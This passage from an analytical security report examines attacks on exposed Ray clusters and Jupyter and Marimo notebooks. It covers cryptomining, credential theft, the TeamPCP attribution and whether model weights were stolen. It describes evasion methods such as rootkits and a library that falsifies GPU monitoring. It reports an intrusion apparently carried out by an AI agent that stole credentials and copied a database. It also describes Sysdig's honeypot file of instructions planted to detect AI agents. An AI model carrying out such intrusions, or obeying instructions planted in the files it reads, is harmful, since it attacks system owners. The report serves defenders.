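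Uri Katz, Oligo's director of research, gives a different reason in CyberScoop's *Open-source software’s archenemy TeamPCP goes back further than anyone thought*. He says the scripts changed much faster than in most attacks of this kind, which are "usually slow, careful". The speed is weaker evidence than the style, because the intruders could read the error messages from every failed job and send a correction to all their machines within 15 minutes. A competent programmer could have worked quickly under those conditions without a language model.

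Still, the conclusion is probably right. Many programmers were using language models by late 2025, and there is no reason to think criminals were an exception. The conclusion matters less than the slogan suggests, because the intruders copied their way in from other people's published demonstrations. Gal Elbaz told CyberScoop that the ability to "orchestrate the attack with AI" was new, but the published evidence is about who wrote the scripts and doesn't show a model directing the attack.

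### Rival miners and attacks on other services

Any intruder who finds an exposed dashboard can use it, and a miner earns less if it shares the processors with other miners. The ShadowRay 2.0 scripts therefore killed programs with the names of common miners. They left the intruders' own miner running, identifying it by the mining pool named in its command line.

The scripts then tried to keep rivals from mining on the machine again. They changed its hosts file, a local list of names and addresses, so that it could no longer find several competing pools, and added firewall rules to block ports that pools often use. A rival who got back in could still start a miner, but the miner would have had trouble sending its work to a pool.

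Some of the scripts also killed any program using more than 25% of a processor, apart from the intruders' own miner. A training run easily uses that much. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the intruders often ended legitimate workloads, so some owners may have lost days of computation. This risked exposing a campaign that otherwise tried to stay hidden, because a researcher is more likely to investigate a crashed training run than a slow one.

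Lumelsky and Elbaz also report firewall changes meant to stop other attackers from reaching the machine. If those rules blocked everyone, they would also have hidden the cluster from internet scans, and a researcher would have counted a compromised cluster as a protected one. Competition between attackers also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If several groups used the same cluster, its job history contains all their commands, and two suspicious connections from one machine may belong to different attackers.

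The intruders used at least some of the machines for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service to make it unavailable. Their tool, Sockstress, opens many connections to a server and prevents them from finishing. Each connection takes up memory, and eventually the server has none left for its real users. Oligo calls ShadowRay 2.0 a botnet, meaning a network of hijacked machines that one operator can use for mining, attacks and other purposes, in large part because the intruders used Sockstress.

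Lumelsky and Elbaz saw the command that launched the tool but withheld the target's name. They describe the targets as production websites, but the command used port 3333, which they say is common among mining pools, so a rival's pool seems a likelier target than an ordinary website. They don't say whether the attack succeeded. They also suggest that the intruders could rent their machines to others who want to attack a service, which is possible, but they present no customer or advertisement.

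### Keeping the mining out of sight

One of the intruders' scripts counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and submitted a mining job that requested 60% of them, leaving the rest for the owner's work. Using more would have earned the intruders more money, but an owner whose cluster slows to a stop will look for the cause.

Lumelsky and Elbaz describe this as a limit on processor use, but Ray doesn't normally stop a program from using more processors than it requested. It only reserves the requested number in its own bookkeeping. One of their screenshots shows 60% of a cluster running at full load, which fits the script. They also found several clusters with 99% of their processing power in use, so either the intruders didn't always use this script or their miners exceeded the limit.

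The intruders also disguised the names of their programs. A Linux process can change its displayed name, and one of theirs used the name of a kernel worker, a routine part of Linux that appears many times on any machine. They called the miner "dns-filter" on some machines. On others they gave it a name resembling Python's, which would not have stood out among the many Python processes on a Ray cluster, and put a dot in front so that ordinary file listings would omit it. The miner sent its results over an encrypted connection on port 443, the port that secure websites use.

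For the second phase, the intruders built a program to unpack and start their other software. It called the Linux kernel directly instead of using the standard library, where many security products watch for suspicious behaviour. On VirusTotal, 28 of 65 antivirus programs flagged the miner.

The GPU evidence is harder to interpret. On some clusters with Nvidia A100s, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent, the Ray dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a hidden miner was using the GPUs, and that the dashboard showed 0% because the miner ran as a subprocess, a separate program that the Ray job had started.

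The 0% reading alone doesn't prove that the intruders had found a way to hide mining on the GPU, and the explanation for it isn't conclusive either. A model that is loaded but idle also fills a GPU's memory while the GPU's use stays at 0%. Nvidia's figure for a GPU's use covers every program running on it, so starting the miner as a separate process should not have been enough to hide it. Something else may have interfered with the reading, or the GPU may have been idle when Oligo looked. The intruders clearly wanted to mine on GPUs, because in the second phase they added a GPU miner and a check for whether the machine had a GPU.

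### SANSAR's false readings

A year later, intruders did hide GPU mining, and researchers could explain how. Elastic Security Labs, the research team at the software company Elastic, observed the attack in late October 2026 and published its findings the next month. It calls the group behind the attack REF3364 and the group's main program SANSAR. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes Elastic's report in detail.

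REF3364 got in through an exposed Ray job agent, the part of Ray that starts submitted commands on a node. The agent can listen on its own port, so closing only the dashboard's port may leave the agent exposed. The intruders first ran jobs that listed the machine's GPUs and sent the list to an outside server, presumably to see whether the machine was worth the effort. They then submitted a job that opened a reverse shell, and added an SSH key so they could return without using Ray.

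After gaining root access, the intruders installed a rootkit as a kernel module, an extension that runs inside the core of the operating system. Programs that list processes, folders or network connections get their information from the kernel, so a rootkit there can hide selected entries from them. The intruders gave the module a name that suggests it controls the machine's temperature.

The attackers compiled the module on the victim's machine, using a standard Linux system for building modules to fit the installed kernel. They also modified the boot image, the small set of files Linux uses in the first moments after it starts, by adding a program that loads the module. Restarting the machine would therefore load the rootkit again before most security software was running.

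The intruders used a separate method to hide their GPU use. Monitoring tools such as nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line program, get their figures from a shared library called NVML. The intruders installed a modified wrapper, a layer of code that changed the library's results before they reached the tools. It set reported GPU use to 0% and removed chosen programs from the list of those using the GPU. It also replaced the temperature with a random number between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius, and the power consumption with one between 100 and 200 watts.

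Adding random numbers was sensible because a busy GPU gets hot and uses a lot of power. A reading of 0% utilisation beside a temperature of 75 degrees would have exposed the miner, and a value that never changed would have looked odd too. But the intruders may have set the power too high, because many data-centre GPUs use well under 100 watts when idle. The wrapper also changes only what software on that machine reports, so an external power meter would still show the real load.

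Ray's dashboard also takes its GPU figures from NVML, so it would probably have shown the same false values. In the ShadowRay 2.0 attacks that Oligo documented, an owner who suspected the Ray dashboard could log in to the machine and check with Nvidia's own tool. On a machine with SANSAR, that tool would also report an idle GPU.

REF3364 had also made its operation harder to shut down by sending SANSAR its instructions over Tor, a network that conceals where a server is. SANSAR can start and stop separate miners for CPUs and GPUs, open a shell for the intruders, and send a stream of connection requests to a chosen address, which would work as a denial-of-service attack. It exits if it detects a debugger, a tool for studying a program while it runs.

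A second backdoor gets its server's address from a smart contract, a small program stored on the public Ethereum blockchain. If a hosting company shuts the server down, the intruders can publish a new address through the contract. No single company can delete the contract, whereas GitLab and GitHub could each interrupt ShadowRay 2.0 by deleting an account.

### The trail to TeamPCP

In their first report on ShadowRay 2.0, Lumelsky and Elbaz called the intruders IronErn440, after their GitLab account, and described them as "entirely new threat actors" compared with the 2024 attackers. Nine months later, *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2026) attributed the campaign to TeamPCP.

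TeamPCP became known under that name in December 2025, when it attacked websites and exposed Docker servers with ransomware. In 2026 it attacked software supply chains by planting malicious code in tools that programmers install. Its targets included the security scanner Trivy and the AI gateway LiteLLM, according to MITRE's *TeamPCP* (2026).

The attribution to TeamPCP depends mainly on one internet domain and two server addresses:

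| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May 2025 | The domain's first security certificates appear in public records |
| 26 July 2025 | A compromised Ray cluster records a command to download a script from the domain |
| 21 September to 2 November 2025 | Reverse shells connect a compromised machine to the first server |
| 15 October to 2 November 2025 | Reverse shells connect another intruder-controlled session to the second server |
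| 2 to 4 November 2025 | Someone logs in to the IronErn440 account on GitLab from the second server |
| 16 November 2025 | The second server receives reverse shells from another victim |
| December 2025 | TeamPCP attacks under its own name, and its GitHub account lists the domain as its official website |
| February 2026 | The domain points to the first server |

The domain is the clearest link to TeamPCP, because the group itself claimed it. Avi Lumelsky told CyberScoop that "they're not even trying to hide their identity". By April 2026, one of the domain's subdomains also redirected visitors to TeamPCP's Telegram channel. This is stronger evidence than a web address in a profile, because only someone who controlled the domain could have set up the redirect. Unless the domain changed hands in 2025, TeamPCP or somebody close to it was therefore attacking Ray clusters by July of that year.

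The first server strengthens this link. It supplied malicious files to Ray clusters on four dates in September and October 2025, and it appears in the first ShadowRay 2.0 report, published before Oligo had connected the campaign with TeamPCP. The domain pointed to the same server in February 2026.

The GitLab logins connect the second server to the people who maintained the campaign's scripts. GitLab gave Lumelsky and Elbaz records showing that someone had used the server's address to log in to IronErn440 and to the older account whose name had survived in a comment. These records are unusually good evidence because an outsider could not have obtained them from a compromised cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz's dates show the server filling its two roles mostly one after the other, with an overlap on 2 November at most, although they write that it filled both "simultaneously". A rented address can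 change customers, but it is unlikely to have done so twice in two weeks between people attacking the same software.

The evidence connecting the two servers is weak. The first leads to TeamPCP and the second to IronErn440. Both servers received reverse shells from compromised Ray clusters, but several groups were competing for those clusters. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that multiple shells on different ports could mean either rival attackers or one group with backup connections. Shells to both servers lasted until 2 November. This might suggest a single operator, but the shells would also have ended together if the owner had switched off a cluster that both groups were using.

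The published evidence best supports the conclusions that TeamPCP, or people who shared its servers, attacked Ray clusters in 2025, and that the people behind IronErn440 managed both the scripts and some of the reverse shells. Oligo's overall conclusion, that these were the same people, is likely given how closely the activity matches in time and method, but it depends more on Oligo's judgement than the login records do.

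### How far back does the group go?

Lumelsky and Elbaz also trace TeamPCP back to 2020 by linking it to attacks that the security company CloudSEK had attributed to a group it called TA-NATALSTATUS. Those attacks used scripts with the same names as TeamPCP's, kept in a folder with the same distinctive name. TA-NATALSTATUS also used a subdomain of TeamPCP's domain as a backup for its main server.

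The backup server is the strongest of these links, because the domain's owner must have set it up or agreed to it. But the domain dates only from May 2025, so it shows a connection only in the last few months of a period that began in 2020. For the earlier years, the case relies on the names of files and folders. Criminals often copy one another's scripts, and anyone who captured one of these could have reused it without changing the names. TeamPCP announced in late 2025 that it had "rebranded", which supports an earlier history but doesn't show how long it was.

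Lumelsky and Elbaz write that they can't be completely certain whether the continuity comes from a new name for the same group, shared operators, or close collaboration between related groups. They still assess that TeamPCP was responsible for ShadowRay 2.0. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* includes their reservation. CyberScoop is less careful, and writes that TeamPCP "was also responsible for attacks dating back to 2020".

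If the longer history is right, TeamPCP's members would have been breaking into exposed servers throughout the first ShadowRay campaign, which changes the meaning of Oligo's earlier remark about "entirely new" attackers. Oligo has not attributed that campaign to them, and its published evidence linking them to Ray begins in July 2025.

### What others have said

Lumelsky and Elbaz thank GitLab and the security company Mandiant for "independent review" and for discussing the technical details. GitLab also supplied the login records and banned the accounts. This makes the evidence more credible, since GitLab could check the part that came from its own systems, but Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say that either company agrees with the attribution.

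MITRE's profile of TeamPCP neither supports nor contradicts Oligo's case. It lists five other names for the group, none of them IronErn440 or TA-NATALSTATUS, and does not mention Ray. But MITRE last changed the profile on 31 July 2026, five days before Oligo published its case. According to MITRE, TeamPCP first concentrated on ransomware and cryptocurrency theft and has been active since at least September 2025. The group was therefore operating while ShadowRay 2.0 was under way, three months before it used its name in public.

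Electronic devices seized by Australian police may eventually provide better evidence of who used the two servers and the GitLab accounts. In late August 2026, the police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP (Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*). The police say the group used malicious open-source software to rob thousands of businesses. The men face 14 charges between them, and the police seized the devices from their homes (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

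The police call both men "principal participants". They would have been about 15 and 17 in 2020, which is young, but not impossibly young, to have started a hacking operation. If the accusations are true, the men may have joined an older group or taken over its tools. Either would fit Oligo's reservation better than a change of name would.

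## What have attackers done with open notebook servers?

Intruders have used open Jupyter servers to mine cryptocurrency, flood other servers with traffic, copy live sports broadcasts and, in one case, encrypt the files they found. Some also collected passwords and cloud keys that could give them access to systems beyond the notebook server. In 2026 attackers collected such credentials through Marimo, a newer notebook tool whose terminal had no login check. Most of the evidence comes from security companies' honeypots, which show in detail how the attacks worked but provide little evidence of how many real servers were compromised.

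### Ransomware without a ransom note

Aqua Security's *Threat Alert*, from around March 2022, describes what Aqua called the first Python ransomware attack on Jupyter. Aqua's researchers had put an open notebook server on the internet and filled it with real notebooks and raw data to make it look like a company's machine. The intruder downloaded encryption tools, then pasted in and ran a Python script that encrypts every file under a chosen folder and then deletes itself.

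The attack stopped early, so the researchers reran the script in their lab to see what it would have done. The intruder left no ransom note. Aqua suggests that the attack was a test, or that the honeypot timed out before it finished. An owner hit by this version would have had nobody to pay and would have needed backups to recover.

Aqua suspects it had encountered this attacker before. The attacker first downloaded a small text file to check that the server would accept commands, and Aqua had seen the same file in many cryptomining attacks on Jupyter. The ransomware may therefore have been a sideline for someone who usually mined cryptocurrency. Aqua also thought the attack might be part of a wider ransomware campaign, but one unfinished attack is weak evidence for that.

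### Qubitstrike

*Qubitstrike* (Bill, 2023) describes a more elaborate attack, which Cado Security Labs, now part of Darktrace, recorded in 2023. Its honeypot was a complete working machine running Jupyter. The researchers had planted files on it containing canary tokens, which are fake credentials that alert their owner when somebody uses them.

Someone connected from an address in Tunisia and opened Jupyter's terminal. Bill thinks the intruder probably found the server through a search engine such as Shodan. The commands came over 195 seconds, which suggests a person was typing them. The intruder looked up the processor type, tested for root access and listed the files in the current folder. The last command downloaded and ran a script from Codeberg, a code-hosting site.

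The script first killed programs with the names of known miners, and it renamed the machine's two standard download tools, probably to avoid setting off alarms. It also contained a function for emptying the system logs. It then started the XMRig miner under a name resembling that of a Python development tool. Scheduled tasks restarted the miner after a reboot, killed rival miners every minute and fetched a fresh copy of the main script every day. The script also gave the intruder a permanent way in by adding an SSH key to the root account and changing the settings so that root could log in.

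To hide the miner, the script compiled a free rootkit called Diamorphine on the victim's machine and loaded it into the Linux kernel. If that failed, it hid the miner with a library that Linux would load into every new program.

### From the notebook to the cloud account

Qubitstrike's script also searched the disk for 28 names often used for files containing credentials for AWS, Google Cloud, Azure, databases, Kubernetes, code repositories and file-transfer programs. The script copied whatever it found into a temporary file, sent the contents to a bot on the messaging service Telegram, and deleted the temporary file. Bill found that the bot passed the messages to a private chat with a single user.

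Cado then received an alert that someone had opened its planted AWS file, and soon afterwards another that someone had tried to use the key. The attempt came from a different computer, at a home internet address in Tunisia. That computer was running Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and the label on the SSH key that the script installed also included the word "Kali". The address may have been the intruder's own, although Bill notes that it could have been a proxy, a machine that relays someone else's traffic.

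The intruder asked AWS which role the key belonged to. Cado saw no further attempts, probably because the answer showed that the key was a decoy. Bill thinks mining was the campaign's main aim, so with a real key the intruder might have rented more machines to mine on. The test ended too soon to show whether that would have happened.

Even this one request is valuable evidence, because Cado recorded both the theft of the key and the first attempt to use it. Oligo Security found many keys on compromised Ray clusters but had no record of anyone using them. The request also shows why cleaning the notebook server isn't enough. A stolen key works until someone revokes it, even if the miner has been deleted and Jupyter shut down.

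The script had a second way to reach other machines. It read the list of computers the root account had previously connected to over SSH, then tried to log in to each one and run itself there. This could work well on a research cluster where the machines accept one another's keys, though Bill does not report that it succeeded anywhere.

In the Codeberg repository, Bill also found a second program that let the operator control machines through the chat service Discord. The program contained a Discord login token, which the researchers used to read the operator's channel. They saw 17 addresses there. These are some of the few signs of Qubitstrike outside the honeypot, but some could have belonged to the operator's test machines or other researchers' computers. Cado's honeypot never received the Discord program, so it is unclear how the two parts of the campaign were related.

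The operator showed no sign of looking for GPUs. The commands typed into the honeypot checked the processor but not the graphics hardware, and the script reported the number of processors to Telegram.

### Network connections for hire or resale

Other intruders wanted the server's internet connection more than its computing power. Aqua Security's *Panamorfi* describes someone who entered a Jupyter honeypot and downloaded two Java programs. One received commands through a Discord channel. The other, a publicly available tool for attacking Minecraft game servers, floods its target with connection requests until the target runs out of resources. When Aqua submitted the files to VirusTotal, only one antivirus program flagged each file.

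Aqua had seen Panamorfi only on Jupyter servers. It used its own security product to block the program that received the attacker's orders, and its report names no target. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing “Panamorfi” Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Campaign Targeting Misconfigured Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) warned of the campaign on 6 August. The alert refers to "reports" of the attacks and describes the same two files, so it is probably based on Aqua's findings rather than an independent sighting.

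In November 2024, Aqua reported that intruders had used Jupyter servers to copy live sports broadcasts (Morag, 2024, *How Threat Hunting Revealed Covert Sports Piracy in Data Science Environments*). They installed FFmpeg, a common free program for recording and converting video, on the hijacked servers and used it to capture the broadcasts and send them to their own servers. According to SecurityWeek, the intruders could then make money from advertising on their illegal channels.

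Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Hijack Jupyter Servers for Sport Stream Ripping* reports that Aqua saw "several dozen events" in which attackers installed and ran FFmpeg on its honeypots. FFmpeg is legitimate software that a data scientist who works with video might well install, so an antivirus program is unlikely to flag it. Aqua's researchers found the piracy by searching their records for unusual behaviour.

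CyberScoop notes that an illegal football stream is not a serious threat to most organisations, but that the notebooks on the same server may contain sensitive information. The pirates had the same access as the people who stole credentials through Qubitstrike, but seem to have used it for a different purpose.

### Two mining campaigns in early 2025

Aqua Security's *Stopping Sobolan Malware with Aqua Runtime Protection* (March 2025) describes an attack on one of the company's own containers on 18 January. The intruder entered through a JupyterLab server that required no login and unpacked an archive of 13 files, including several miners.

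One of the scripts killed any process using more than three processor cores (300% CPU), checking every 15 seconds. Preparing a large dataset can use that much, so on a real research machine the owner's jobs might have kept stopping for no visible reason. Another script added a fake password prompt to the terminal and disconnected anyone who didn't know the intruder's password. This would have locked the owner out of new terminals, but the owner could probably still have run notebook cells, because Jupyter doesn't start a kernel through a terminal.

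A third program inspected the machine's SSH credentials, though Aqua does not report that it sent any of them elsewhere. Aqua thinks one of the miners was connecting to a mining pool disguised as a PostgreSQL database, because the miner contained none of the usual code for communicating with one.

The same month, Cado Security's *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* described an attack on the company's Jupyter honeypot. The intruder ran commands to install a Windows package and, if that failed, to fetch a script that installed a Linux version of the same miner. The attackers stored the miner in encrypted form on several code-hosting sites so that it would still be available if one site removed it.

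The schedule Cado prints from the Linux script would run one of the script's programs once an hour, at ten past, though Cado writes that it was scheduled for every ten minutes. Other entries are set for 20, 30 and 40 minutes past. The discrepancy hardly matters, because a loop in the same script restarted the programs about once a minute.

To these attackers, an open Jupyter server was probably just another machine that could run a miner. One of their servers also held a version of the attack for websites written in PHP. Cado found similarities between this campaign and two others, one against Ivanti's remote-access product in January 2024 and one against unpatched web servers in South Korea. Cado describes no theft of credentials.

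### Marimo's missing login check

The Jupyter servers in these cases were open because of how someone had set them up, often by turning off the token. Marimo, an open-source Python notebook that its developers offer as a modern alternative to Jupyter, could be exposed even with the login on. It also has a terminal in the browser.

OSV's *Marimo* (2026) reproduces the public advisory on the flaw, CVE-2026-39987. A browser communicates with Marimo over several WebSockets, which are two-way connections that stay open. Marimo's general login code marked each connection as logged in or not, but it did not block connections that weren't logged in, so each part of the program had to do that itself. The part that handles the notebook did, but the part that handles the terminal checked only whether the server was in editing mode and whether the operating system supported terminals before opening a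 command line.

Anyone who could reach the Marimo server could get a working terminal with one connection, even if the owner had set a token. In Marimo's default Docker setup, the terminal ran as root.

The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0. The advisory lists versions up to 0.20.4 as affected, but marimo's *Security Release CWE 306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* gives the last affected version as 0.22.5. Someone running version 0.22 who read only the advisory could have thought they were safe.

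### How soon the attacks came

Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up vulnerable Marimo servers as honeypots within hours of the advisory, which appeared on 8 April at 21:50 UTC. The first attack on them came at 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory (Sysdig, *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE*, 2026). Attackers may have reached other servers sooner.

The intruder first ran a short script to confirm the flaw could be exploited, then disconnected after nine seconds. Two minutes later, somebody reconnected from the same address and looked around by hand. In a third session, which lasted less than three minutes, the intruder opened a settings file, found the fake AWS keys that Sysdig had left there, tried to read every other file in the folder and searched for SSH keys. The intruder came back over an hour later and read the settings file again, but never installed a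 cryptocurrency miner.

Sysdig says no public exploit existed at the time and that the attacker built one from the advisory's description. It takes the speed as a sign that attackers use AI to read advisories and write exploits. That may be true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it. The advisory, as OSV reproduces it, includes a short program that demonstrates the attack, and Endor Labs' *Root in One Request* also says the advisory contains a full working example. If the program was there from the start, the attacker only had to copy it.

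More attackers followed within days. *CVE-2026-39987 update* (Clark, 2026) counted 662 attack events on Sysdig's honeypots between 11 and 14 April. The intruders most often searched environment variables for keys and passwords. One tried more than 15 kinds of reverse shell without success, then took a database password from the environment and logged in to a decoy PostgreSQL database. Another used a stolen password to copy the contents of a decoy Redis database, including what looked like an administrator's session.

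One intruder installed a backdoor, a program that gives continuing remote access, from a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The page's name imitated Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, and the backdoor was named after a real tool for running AI agents on Kubernetes. The page stored files but no model, so tools that scan models for hidden code would have missed it. None of the 16 reputation services that Sysdig consulted listed Hugging Face's address as malicious.

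NVD's *CVE-2026-39987 Detail* (2026) records that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April and gave federal agencies until 7 May to deal with it. Attackers had already been using the flaw for two weeks when CISA listed it.

### An AI agent and a human operator

On 10 May, an intruder got from a Marimo notebook to the contents of an internal database in about 69 minutes. Clark (2026) says in *AI agent at the wheel* that this took under an hour, but the post's timeline runs from 18:23 to 19:32. The intruder took two cloud credentials from the notebook's machine and used them about an hour later to get an SSH key from AWS Secrets Manager, a service that stores passwords and keys. The intruder then used the key to log in to a bastion host, a machine through which staff reach an internal network, and copied the database from there in under two minutes.

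Clark argues that an AI agent, a language model that issues commands and reads the results, ran the later stages. This is the most likely explanation, although part of the argument is unconvincing. Clark points out that the intruder went straight for a table called "credential" without knowing what application the database belonged to, but the intruder had asked for a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and could have found the name there. A note in Chinese among the commands, meaning roughly "see what else we can do", is better evidence because ready-made scripts don't usually contain such remarks. The commands also arrived too fast, and from too many addresses, for a person to be typing them, and they separated and shortened their output in ways that would help a program read it.

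In September, Sysdig reported a faster attack through the same flaw and attributed the attack to a person. According to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026), the intruder retrieved an AWS key four seconds after connecting to the notebook and had logged in to an SSH gateway within eight seconds of connecting.

The eight-second run replayed steps the operator had already worked out. Mascellino (2026), in *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*, reports that the operator had spent about four hours in earlier sessions writing and correcting the tools, and had stored eight scripts on the notebook's machine. A single command then ran the whole sequence. The full visit lasted nine hours and included more than 850 commands. The eight seconds therefore exclude the time an attacker needs to find a route through an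 unfamiliar network.

Sysdig's main evidence that the operator was human comes from a file it had placed in the container, with instructions for any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI agent that Sysdig had seen attack through this flaw repeated the marker, but this operator opened the file twice and didn't. An agent that ignores instructions in the files it reads wouldn't have repeated the marker either, so this evidence isn't conclusive by itself, though four hours of debugging by hand also suggests a person.

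The container was probably Sysdig's own honeypot, since the company could plant a file in it, and the gateway may well have been a decoy too. If so, the eight seconds don't mean that the attacker broke into any company's network. The attack worked because a key accessible from the notebook had permission to read the gateway's SSH key, a mistake a real organisation could easily make.

### The cases compared

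| Date | Case | Tool | Entry | Purpose | Credentials taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About March 2022 | Python ransomware | Jupyter Notebook | Open server | Encrypting files | None reported |
| October 2023 | Qubitstrike | Jupyter | Open server, through the terminal | Mining and credential theft | Yes, and the intruder tried a planted AWS key elsewhere |
| August 2024 | Panamorfi | Jupyter Notebook | Open server | Denial-of-service attacks | None reported |
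| November 2024 | Sports piracy | JupyterLab and Jupyter Notebook | Open server | Copying broadcasts | None reported |
| March 2025 | Sobolan | JupyterLab | Open server | Mining | SSH credentials inspected, no theft reported |
| March 2025 | Windows and Linux miner | Jupyter | Open server | Mining | None reported |
| April 2026 | First Marimo attacks | Marimo | Missing login check | Credential theft, and in one case a backdoor | Yes, and intruders used planted passwords on decoy databases |
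| May 2026 | Attack attributed to an AI agent | Marimo | Missing login check | Copying a database | AWS keys, an SSH key and a database password |
| September 2026 | Eight-second attack | Marimo | Missing login check | Reaching an SSH gateway | AWS keys and an SSH key |

The dates are those of the reports, except for the Marimo attack in May. Credentials feature much more in the Marimo cases than in most of the Jupyter ones. This may be because attackers have become more interested in cloud accounts, but Sysdig also deliberately left credentials where an intruder would find them, and Qubitstrike was already collecting credentials in 2023.

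### What honeypots can and cannot show

Honeypots matter more for studying attacks on Jupyter than on Ray. Oligo Security found real victims through Ray's job history, but Jupyter has no comparable public list of the commands people have run, and researchers who looked through a stranger's files would be intruding themselves. It is much easier for them to set up their own notebook server and wait for attackers.

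Honeypots reliably show that somebody attempted an attack, and how, but not how many real servers fell to the same attack, because the researchers see only their own machines. Event counts don't help much, since one persistent attacker can generate many events and a company that runs more honeypots will record more. The 662 events that Clark counted came from about a dozen sources, and a single address produced 195 of them.

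Some evidence suggests that attacks have affected real owners, though it doesn't establish how many. Bill saw 17 addresses in Qubitstrike's Discord channel, and Aqua found infected JupyterLab servers through Shodan in 2022. Aqua's report on sports piracy, as quoted by CyberScoop, describes exposed personal, corporate and startup notebooks as "actively exploited".

The bait also affects what researchers see. Cado saw an intruder use a stolen key only because it had planted one that would raise an alarm. On a honeypot with no keys, the same intruder would have looked like an ordinary miner. So "none reported" in the table doesn't mean that an intruder would have left real credentials alone. Attacks on honeypots also tend to end early, because the machine shuts down, as Aqua suspected with the ransomware, or because the intruder notices the trap.

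Security companies also prefer to write about new attacks. Aqua mentions many mining attacks on Jupyter only in passing, to say that it had already seen the ransomware intruder's test file in them. Ordinary mining probably makes up a larger share of attacks on open notebooks than of the published cases.

None of these reports shows that an intruder reached a GPU through a notebook. The descriptions of the honeypots don't mention GPUs, and renting GPU machines as decoys would be expensive. Intruders who want GPUs can check for them and leave if there are none. Some Ray attackers listed a machine's hardware before going further. On a honeypot without a GPU, an intruder who did this might leave only a record of a short connection and a command or two, much like the 125 addresses that Sysdig saw probing its Marimo servers in the first 12 hours without breaking in.

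## Were model weights reached, and were any stolen?

Intruders broke into machines that held model weights in the 2025 ShadowRay campaign, and very probably in the first ShadowRay campaign too. They could most likely read the weight files, but no public evidence shows that they copied any off the machines. As of early December 2026, no one is confirmed to have stolen weights through an exposed Ray dashboard or notebook server.

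It helps to grade the evidence, because news coverage often treats "exposed", "accessed" and "stolen" as the same thing. Weights are present if the files are on a compromised machine or on storage connected to it. They are readable if the intruder's account had permission to open them. They count as copied out only if there is evidence that they left, such as a transfer log or a copy found elsewhere.

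| Campaign | Present | Readable | Copied out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ShadowRay campaign, 2023 to 2024 | Very likely, because the clusters ran AI models in production | Very likely | No evidence |
| ShadowRay 2.0, 2025 | Yes, on some machines and one network drive | Very likely | No evidence |
| SANSAR, 2026 | Not reported | Unknown, though the intruders had root access | No evidence |
| Jupyter and Marimo attacks, 2022 to 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | No evidence |

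Most of the machines in the notebook attacks were decoys, so these attacks provide little evidence about whether intruders reach or steal model weights. Security companies planted fake cloud keys on several of them, but none reports planting a model to see whether an intruder would take it.

### What the ShadowRay reports found

In 2024 Oligo Security reported that intruders had compromised production AI workloads, the systems in which companies train or run models for real use. It warned that an attacker could steal the models, make them less accurate or interfere with their training. Oligo also said that training machines usually have access to models and datasets, on disk or in remote storage, but this was a statement about AI systems in general. The report's text doesn't identify a particular weights file on a particular cluster.

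The evidence that intruders could read the weights is indirect but strong. A cluster can't run a model without loading its weights, and a job submitted by a stranger normally runs under the same account as the owner's jobs. Many of the clusters also ran as root.

In the 2025 report, Lumelsky and Elbaz describe finding model files on some compromised machines. These included weights saved by PyTorch, a common tool for building models, and a frozen graph, which is a single file containing both a model's structure and its weights. They describe the models as proprietary and custom-made. A thief could run a frozen graph almost immediately. Running the PyTorch weights would also require code that describes the model's structure, but the machines held the companies' source code too.

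In the second phase of the campaign, one compromised server had an attached network drive holding a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, AI models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the archive as everything the company had done for the past few years. They also say in a caption that it would expand to "petabytes", which is almost certainly a mistake, because even one petabyte is more than 4,000 times the archive's size and model weights hardly compress at all.

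Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say who made the archive, and they describe no transfer of it. It was probably the company's own backup, though intruders also pack files into an archive before stealing them.

### A summary that goes further than its source

A short summary of ShadowRay 2.0 by the cloud security company Wiz lists proprietary AI models and datasets among the things the intruders exfiltrated (copied out). Lumelsky and Elbaz, who wrote the primary report, said only that attackers "could steal them". In the same part, they state that the intruders "discovered and exfiltrated" the credentials for a MySQL database. Their report therefore supports the claim that the intruders took a database login, but not that they took a model.

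The Wiz summary describes the same accounts, tools and two phases as Oligo's report. It adds no evidence of its own, such as a separate observation of a theft.

Loose wording in Oligo's own reports could explain the difference. The 2025 report says in passing that the 2024 attackers exfiltrated data from live AI workloads, and the 2024 report says that a "trove of sensitive information has been leaked". Neither report gives an example of a model being copied out of a cluster.

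The evidence is better for passwords than for weights because a password fits in the printed output of a Ray job, which anyone who opens the dashboard can read, including a researcher. An intruder who wanted the weights would have to upload them somewhere, and Oligo reports no upload command in the job history. That is some evidence against theft through submitted jobs, but hardly any against theft through reverse shells, because the history doesn't record commands run in them.

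### From the interface to weights stored elsewhere

The machine behind an exposed dashboard or notebook may not store any weights itself, but it usually has access to the storage where the group keeps them.

The simplest route is a network drive like the one with the archive. Once an administrator attaches the drive, it looks like an ordinary folder, and programs can usually open its files without a password. An intruder's job can list the folder and read the checkpoints in it. This can work even if the file server has no public address and no security flaw, because the request comes from a machine that is already allowed to connect. Ordinary file permissions still apply, and some file servers don't give another machine's root account special privileges, so control of the node doesn't guarantee access to every file.

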